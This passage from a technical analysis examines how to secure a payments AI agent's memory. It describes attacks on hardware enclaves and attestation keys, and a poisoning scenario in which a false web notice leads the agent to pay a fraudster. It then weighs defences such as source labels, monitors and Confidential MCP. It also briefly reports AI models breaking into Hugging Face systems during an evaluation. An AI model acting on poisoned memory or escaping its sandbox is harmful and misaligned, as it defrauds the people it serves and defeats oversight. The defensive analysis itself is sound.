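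In Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BREAKFAST* (2026), the hypervisor tricks the co-processor into writing values that the attacker chose. The Hacker News (2026) describes two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Skyfall and Mior. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the start-up firmware. On 14 September 2026, the same outlet reported DDRop, an attack on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

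### A secret that updates can't replace

Updates repair an AMD machine's attestation partly through the way it derives its keys. The processor starts from a root secret in the chip and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form, the key for firmware version *v* is

*K*ᵥ = H(*K*ᵥ₊₁)

with the root secret at the top of the chain, at version 255. Anyone who steals the key for version 5 can compute the key for version 4 but not for version 6. When AMD fixes a flaw, it raises the version number, and customers can refuse reports signed with older keys.

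In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the security co-processor by exploiting a flaw in how it loads old firmware. AMD had blocked such code from reading the fuses that store the secret but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin used this gap to recover the secret. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including unreleased ones.

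The attack needs full control of the server's software and firmware, which a cloud operator has, but no physical tampering. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on AMD's Milan processors. Later AMD processors check decrypted firmware in a way that fixes the loading flaw, but their fuses may still have the same weakness.

### Why a forged attestation is worse than a leaked password

If the agent leaks a bank password, the firm can change it, but a thief with a stolen attestation key can set up a fake enclave that passes the firm's checks and collect whatever secrets the firm would send to a real one.

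Suppose an employee of the cloud company steals a report-signing key from one server. They run a copy of the payments agent on an ordinary computer, where they can see everything it does, and contact the firm's key broker. They use the stolen key to sign a report containing the broker's random number, the approved measurement and their own public key. The report passes every check, so the broker sends them the key that decrypts the memory store. The employee already has the encrypted store, because the cloud company keeps it on its disks, and can now decrypt it.

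The fake agent could also pay the wrong account while reporting that everything was normal. The TEE.fail researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could read a user's data and return incorrect output while still faking a successful attestation.

The stolen key doesn't have to come from the firm's own cloud provider. A broker that accepts any genuine Intel machine would also accept a report signed with a key taken from a privately owned server. One stolen key can therefore endanger many firms until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key.

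Protecting the GPU separately may not help. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running AI workloads without any protection. They also took a secret directly from an enclave on the Secret blockchain network, without using the stolen attestation key. Better protection for attestation keys would therefore stop fake enclaves but not every theft through the memory bus.

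### What the makers reply

Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM. It says it stated this limit in 2021 and doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It points to an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which adds protection against attacks that redirect addresses, as Battering RAM does. The encryption stays deterministic in this mode, so an attacker could presumably still build a dictionary of encrypted values.

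Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected but does not change the company's position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors.

AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. A month earlier, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gave the same reason for taking no action on a report from a group that included the Battering RAM researchers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to the platform, argues that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model.

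That argument holds for the specification, since the makers did publish the limit, but it doesn't help a customer who bought an enclave to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in several blockchain services, which let strangers host machines and relied on attestation to keep those hosts honest.

The scope argument also doesn't cover attacks through software. AMD issued fixes for Skyfall and Mior dated 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News reports that server makers will get the remaining firmware only in November and December. Customers must then wait for their server maker or cloud company to install it.

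AMD's reply to Shen and Qin is harder to defend. An internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But AMD couldn't remove that flaw from existing Milan chips because the faulty code in them is permanent. Its 2021 fix relied on the chain of keys to distinguish old firmware from new, and Shen and Qin's second step defeats that chain. A firm that keeps long-term secrets should probably have its broker refuse Milan machines.

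Google and Intel reviewed TDX together in 2025 and found several vulnerabilities. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* and conclude that confidential computing needs repeated refinement and other security controls around it. Although such joint reviews find problems, they are a reason to trust TDX more, because they let Intel fix flaws before attackers learn of them.

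### Proving where a machine is

If the makers won't stop physical attacks, the firm can try to keep hostile people away from the machine. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud company is well suited to this, because it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. This reasoning seems plausible for the company itself, but less so for a bribed technician or an intruder with a stolen badge.

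The firm also needs evidence that its agent runs in that company's building, because an ordinary attestation report identifies the code and the chip but not the location. Sakurai compares five ways to provide such evidence:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Platforms | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP | Apparently open only to cloud companies |
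| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's identifiers and software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, from Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud company, through a separate security module | Prototype on TDX | Adds another component that attackers could target |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, through a shared registry | Machines whose chip identifiers it has registered | Costly checks and a majority vote for each addition |
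| TEE Anchor | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA | Relies on the owner's physical security |

TEE Anchor is Sakurai's own design, so the comparison is not neutral. The owner signs a certificate for each chip's unique identifier, and the customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds, while the security module in Rezabek and colleagues' design needs roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to sign its evidence. Either delay is negligible for an agent that attests once at start-up.

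This check would stop an attacker using a key stolen from a server in a garage. Sakurai notes that even a forged report is tied to the identity of the chip whose key the attacker stole, and that chip wouldn't be on the cloud company's list. The check would not stop the dishonest employee in the earlier example, because the stolen key came from a listed chip. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines.

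Proof of location also does not protect against the Fabricked and TDXRay attacks, because an intruder could carry out either one by taking over the hypervisor on a machine in the right building. The firm must again trust the operator, though for less than it would without an enclave, since an administrator can no longer read the agent's memory directly.

A service can also hide which machine handles which user. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, has a component that hides users' IP addresses. An operator who tampers with one server would then get data from whichever users happened to reach it, and would have to compromise many servers to be likely to get a particular firm's data.

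This works better for single requests than for an agent with its own memory. The payments agent must open the same encrypted volume each time it starts, so an operator who knows which volume belongs to the firm can see which server it is attached to and tamper with that server. To prevent this, the storage service would also have to hide which firm owns the volume.

### Months of memory instead of one request

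When a service deletes everything after replying, an attacker has to compromise the right machine at the right moment, and gets only one conversation. But one forged attestation report could be enough to obtain the payments agent's entire store, which may hold every supplier's account number, months of payment history and any passwords employees have pasted into it.

The operator can also copy the encrypted volume today and wait until somebody finds a way to steal its key. The copy would still contain notes that the firm has since deleted. Changing the key after learning of a new attack protects only the notes the firm writes from then on.

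Someone with the volume's key could also change the notes. The log root on the firm's own computer would expose a change to an old record, such as the one holding the supplier's true account number. But a fake agent could add a new record with a false number, which would look like ordinary work in the log.

The firm can reduce these losses without waiting for better chips:

- The broker can release keys only to listed chips and alert an employee when a machine that nobody started asks for one.
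- The firm can divide the memory into volumes with separate keys, for example by supplier, and release only those a task needs.
- It can keep bank passwords out of the store and issue temporary credentials instead.
- It can keep the notes on its own computers and send the agent only the relevant ones.

The last option protects the archive best, but it leaves the notes in each prompt exposed to an attack like TDXRay, and over several months an operator could collect many of them. The firm also loses some of the convenience of renting the whole system.

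### What would settle the question

The most useful hardware change would be memory encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time the processor writes the same data. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this, but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this feature so that servers could protect up to a terabyte, and say that combining varied ciphertext with that much memory needs more research. Sakurai considers a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. New chips would also need to detect altered or outdated data, since varying the ciphertext alone wouldn't stop an attack like Battering RAM.

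To counter their attack, Shen and Qin recommend that AMD write-protect the fuses that hold the root secret and require the error checks that it designed for those fuses but left switched off. Firms could judge progress partly by the makers' documents. If a maker brought bus attacks within its stated scope, it would have to treat the next one as a flaw to fix.

Existing tests mostly measure whether an attack can extract one key or one prompt. A better test for agents would give independent teams a current server running an agent with several months of invented notes and planted passwords. One team would control only the hypervisor, and another could also open the machine. The researchers would record how many notes each team recovered, how long it took, how much it spent and whether the key broker raised an alarm. They should run the test with Intel's integrity mode switched on, with AMD's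 latest firmware, and with a tokeniser that hides its memory accesses.

A cloud company could test its physical security by hiring outside testers to work as technicians in one of its data centres and try to attach a harmless dummy device to a listed server. If they succeeded unnoticed, proof of location would give much less assurance. Cloud companies may be reluctant to publish such results, but without them the firm can rely only on the cloud company's reputation.

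## Which attackers each control stops, and how the controls combine

Enclave isolation would not have prevented the payment to the false account, even with a flawless processor in a well-guarded data centre. The author of the web page never touched the server, and the payments agent ran the code the firm had approved. The other controls also fail against some attackers. A source label, for example, can stop an attack through the web page but not one by an operator who can rewrite the label.

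The table shows what each control does on its own against the four attackers in the supplier case, if the firm has set it up properly.

| Attacker | Scoring memories | Source labels and an action gate | Enclave around the agent | Giving the agent less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the web page | Catches commands, but often misses plain false facts | Block the payment | No effect | Blocks the payment if the account must come from the ledger |
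| Someone who shares the memory | Little effect | Block web text, but not a false number that a trusted user typed | No effect | Separate stores keep the note away from the payments agent |
| Intruder at the look-up service | Little effect | Fail if the firm has marked the service as trusted | No effect | Blocks the payment as above, and limits what the service learns |
| Operator of the machine | No effect | No effect | Stops ordinary reading and tampering | Only limits enforced elsewhere, such as at the bank, still hold |

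### The attackers one at a time

Labels are more dependable than scores against the web page because the gate's decision doesn't depend on wording. *SPA* (2026), a system that carries labels from one request to the next, rejects a tool call if any argument isn't trusted enough for that tool. So the account number alone would block the payment, even though a trusted employee had requested it.

The enclave has no effect here because attestation verifies the agent's program but not the notes it reads. The firm can therefore receive a valid attestation report for an agent that is about to pay a fraudster.

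If an honest colleague's agent saves the web notice to a shared store, the note keeps its untrusted label and the gate still works. A dishonest colleague is harder to stop. Louck assigns authority by origin, so a user or an approved tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform one, and untrusted content has no authority. If a purchasing clerk typed in a false account number, it would have a user's authority and could justify a payment. To prevent this, the firm would need to let only finance staff vouch for bank details and require a second person to confirm any change. An enclave doesn't help, because the clerk's entry arrives through the proper interface.

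Separate memory stores would keep the clerk's entry away from the payments agent, but they would withhold useful notes too. In a scripted test by Ouyang and Hou, a setting that withheld all recalled memories blocked all three kinds of attack but failed all four legitimate tasks, including answering a harmless question from a stored document. Their own system blocked the same attacks and completed all four tasks. The test only imitated published systems that withhold memories. Every legitimate task depended on memory, so the test shows the worst case for withholding.

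An intruder who controls the company register's look-up service can return the false number directly. Ouyang and Hou call such tools "semi-trusted", because a signature can prove which tool sent an answer while an attacker may still have influenced the content. If the firm has marked the service as fully trusted, the gate accepts the number. An enclave around the service would expose an intruder who had replaced its program, because the program's measurement would change, but not one who had edited the register's database.

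Ouyang and Hou assume that nobody can alter the host's software or read the private signing keys, but the operator of an ordinary rented server may be able to do both. The operator could then relabel a note and sign it with a valid key, and the gate would allow the payment. The operator could change risk scores just as easily.

Whether restraint stops the operator depends on who enforces it. The administrator of the machine can still edit a file that the firm has made read-only for the agent. But if the bank accepts payments only to approved accounts, the operator can't get around that limit by changing the agent, because the bank enforces it on its own computers.

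### Labels, keys and the gate inside the enclave

Labels and enclaves can make up for each other's main weakness, because labels need a computer that nobody can tamper with, and an enclave needs something to judge the data its code reads. *APPA* (2026), a label system for agents, lists what must work correctly for its labels to hold: the monitor that applies them, the settings for each deployment, the description of each tool, the outside services that rule on authority, and the routines that check or convert data. The firm could move all of these except the outside services into the enclave, along with the signing keys.

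The agent should not be able to change the monitor, even though both run in the same confidential virtual machine. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor at the boundary between an agent and the rest of the system. The monitor records what the agent reads, and nothing the agent writes can add to the record of trusted material. When the agent tries to act, the monitor first checks whether a rule forbids the action, then whether the values it depends on came from a trusted source. Omega's privilege levels would suit this arrangement, with the monitor running at a higher privilege level than the agent.

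In the supplier case, the combined design would work as follows:

1. The firm's key broker checks the attestation report and releases the signing key to the monitor in the enclave.
2. The agent reads the false notice. The monitor labels the text as untrusted, passes the label to the agent's note and signs the record.
3. A cloud employee tries to change the label but has no key to sign the altered record. Restoring an old copy of the store also fails, because the broker has the latest log root.
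4. Three weeks later, the gate finds that the account number came from an untrusted note. It refuses the payment and sends the finance department a proposed change.
5. The attestation report includes a hash of the gate's rules, so the firm can check that the operator hasn't replaced them with laxer ones.

Ouyang and Hou suggest keeping the signing keys in an enclave but didn't test this. They also suggest attesting the model. A tampered model, or a hostile server standing in for it, could put a false account number in a note whose recorded parents were all trustworthy. Lineage can't detect this, but attestation could show that the approved weights were running. Attestation wouldn't help if somebody had tampered with the weights before the firm approved them.

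In Kairos, the monitor sees the model's inputs and outputs but not how the model got from one to the other. Running the monitor in the enclave protects its records from the operator, but the monitor still has to infer whether the false notice influenced a particular request.

### Attested tools as trusted channels

Source labels, like Louck's guarantee, depend on correctly identifying the channel. Attestation can supply some evidence of the channel's identity. co-browser's tool server, *attestable-mcp-server*, runs in an enclave and proves which code it is running while the client sets up the encrypted connection. The client can check that the code matches a public build, which anyone can repeat to confirm the expected value.

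A web service often decrypts traffic at the edge of its network, before the data reaches the program that uses it. An operator there could replace the register's answer before the monitor labelled it. *OpenHTTPA* (King and Wang, 2026) proposes a version of the web's HTTP protocol in which the encrypted session ends inside the enclave.

After a network check verifies a message's source, the agent has to keep a record of that source for the label rules to use. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that this record may be lost if the checks and rules operate separately. It proposes attaching the source to the message as a label and carrying that label into memory and derived results. The rules could also limit which sources the agent queries. If a payment requires an account number from a certain class of source, the agent would query only sources in that class.

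Better evidence of origin could also make the gate less restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify looser rules for a limited purpose. The firm might let the agent use a signed invoice to fill in a payment reference but not to change the payee. The signature would show who sent the invoice, and the rule would limit the damage if the sender was dishonest.

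### What still fails

A trusted tool that returns false data remains the hardest case, because every check still passes when the register's own database is wrong. The firm can require a second source, but for a new supplier there may not be one that is independent of the register.

Two controls may also share a weak point. Suppose the gate and the bank's list of approved payees each miss one false account number in twenty. If their failures were unrelated, only about one in 400 would get past both. But if the gate relies on the ledger and the firm builds the bank's list from the same ledger, one false entry there gets past both.

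Putting everything in one enclave creates the same problem. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from current processors, and an attacker with a stolen key could obtain the signing key, forge labels and run a fake gate. The firm should therefore keep some checks elsewhere, such as the log root in its own office and the payee limit at the bank.

The combined design also doesn't cover false answers that trigger no action, or an employee who approves the false account. It can't keep the agent running either. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that an operator can still stop a protected workload or refuse to run it. The same page lists flaws in the enclosed application and insecure network connections among the risks NVIDIA's design doesn't cover.

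### Confidential MCP

Confidential MCP is the most visible attempt to combine an action gate with an enclave. It runs the policy check for tool calls inside the enclave. The open-source project AgenTrust publishes an implementation, *cMCP* (2026), which it describes as a gateway that receives the agent's tool calls before they reach the tool servers. The gateway checks each call against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of the content.

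At start-up, the gateway adds its code, rules and settings to the hardware's attestation report, and it attests again whenever the rules change. It logs each call and decision in a chain of hashes. At the end of a session, or after every call if the firm prefers, it issues a signed claim about what happened. The signing key never leaves the enclave, so the operator can't use it to forge the log.

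For the payments agent, this protects the gateway from the cloud operator but leaves out much of the combined design. The gateway's documentation describes rules for tool calls but no source labels that follow a note through memory. The enclave covers only the gateway, so the agent and its notes need their own protection. If the operator changed the account number in an unprotected memory store, the gateway would receive a well-formed request to pay the wrong account. It would catch this request if the firm had written a rule that allowed only approved payees.

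The gateway also checks and logs only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can reach the bank by another route, the rules don't apply and the payment isn't logged. The firm has to block other network routes and give the bank credentials only to the gateway. This is one reason to combine restraint with enclaves.

Siddique (2026) limits the claims in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* to the gateway and plans to attest the tool servers in a later phase. He also says that attestation doesn't prove the rules are right, that side channels remain a risk, and that the threat model doesn't include an attacker with physical access to the machine.

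The project's claims have become more cautious. In June 2026, its page *cMCP* (2026) said that only the signed claim leaves the enclave, although a tool call must also leave it to reach an outside tool. The current page says that what the host can read also depends on the rules for outgoing traffic. It also warns that software mode, which lets developers try the gateway on any computer, has no hardware isolation. In version 0.3.0, a gateway running in this mode with the default network address accepted connections from other machines without a password. Version 0.4.0 does not allow that combination.

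### TRACE and what a valid record proves

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed standard format for such claims. It combines existing standards for attestation, software builds, workload identities and public logs. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) gives a sample record for a payments agent that made three tool calls. The table shows what the main fields contain and what they would leave unknown after the payment to the false account.

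| Field | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The type of chip and the measurement of the software | Whether the software has a flaw |
| Model | The provider, the version and a hash of the weights | Whether the model was right to rely on the note |
| Policy | A hash of the rules and whether the gateway enforced them | Whether the rules were adequate |
| Data class | How sensitive the data was | Whether the data was true |
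| Tool transcript | The number of calls and a hash of the log | Where the account number came from |

The record also contains the agent's identity, details of how its software was built, a verifier's verdict and a reference to an entry in a public log. An auditor could use it to show that the firm's approved rules were in force when the money was sent. The auditor should also check the enforcement mode, because in advisory mode the gateway logs forbidden calls but still lets them proceed.

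If the agent uses a model on the provider's servers, a gateway can't measure the weights itself, so the hash in the model field presumably depends on the provider's statement. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts attestation of an agent's code with SVIP, a method for verifying that a specific model produced a specific output. Even with both, the firm would know only that the right model had produced the payment request, which could still be based on the false note.

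Continuous checks would have a similar limit. An attacker can compromise a program after the usual check at start-up, according to the *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) therefore adds evidence about the running system to evidence about the hardware and installed software. This could expose a change to the agent's program during those three weeks, but not a poisoned note, which leaves the program unchanged.

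*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body, proposes a more detailed format for signed records of messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. An investigator could use such a record to find the session in which the agent read the false notice. The record would also contain much more private information than a list of hashes, so the firm would have to protect it as carefully as the memory store.

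### Who is behind TRACE

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Linux Foundation (2026) announced this on 25 August and named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers. AMD and Intel make the processors that TRACE depends on. Siddique, who leads TRACE, is OPAQUE's chief platform officer.

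He openly describes a business model in which anyone could produce the evidence with free tools, while companies would charge to vouch for it, as certificate authorities do for websites. He concedes that this could concentrate power in a few authorities, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer. Under the Linux Foundation, other companies may have more influence over the format, but customers will still depend on the chip makers' keys.

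The foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks. Download counts can include automated installations, so they don't show how many firms use the library. It is unclear who will run the technical work. Both announcements originally said that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host it, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the two organisations later removed all mentions of the coalition.

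OPAQUE (2026) argues for TRACE by citing an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OPAQUE is right that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. But an enclave does not stop a misbehaving agent from getting out, and a signed record would mainly have helped investigators afterwards.

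### Tests so far

Siddique reports that cMCP's software has verified a genuine AMD attestation report from Microsoft's cloud and a genuine Intel one from Google's. These checks, which the project ran itself, show that the verifier accepts real evidence, but not that the gateway withstands an attacker. The project hasn't yet validated the version for Trusted Platform Modules, the separate security chips in many computers, in the same way. Support for confidential GPUs is still planned.

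The project's documentation and the two TRACE announcements don't describe any attack test by outside researchers. The project calls cMCP a developer preview that may change before version 1.0, and Siddique says the project still needs contributions, including reports from real workloads.

The research systems have similar gaps. Omega's published results come from its own developers and an unfinished prototype. Ouyang and Hou tested labels and signatures without an enclave and largely left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. So neither set of results shows whether labels, signing keys and a gate would work together in an enclave while one attacker feeds the agent false notes and another controls the machine.
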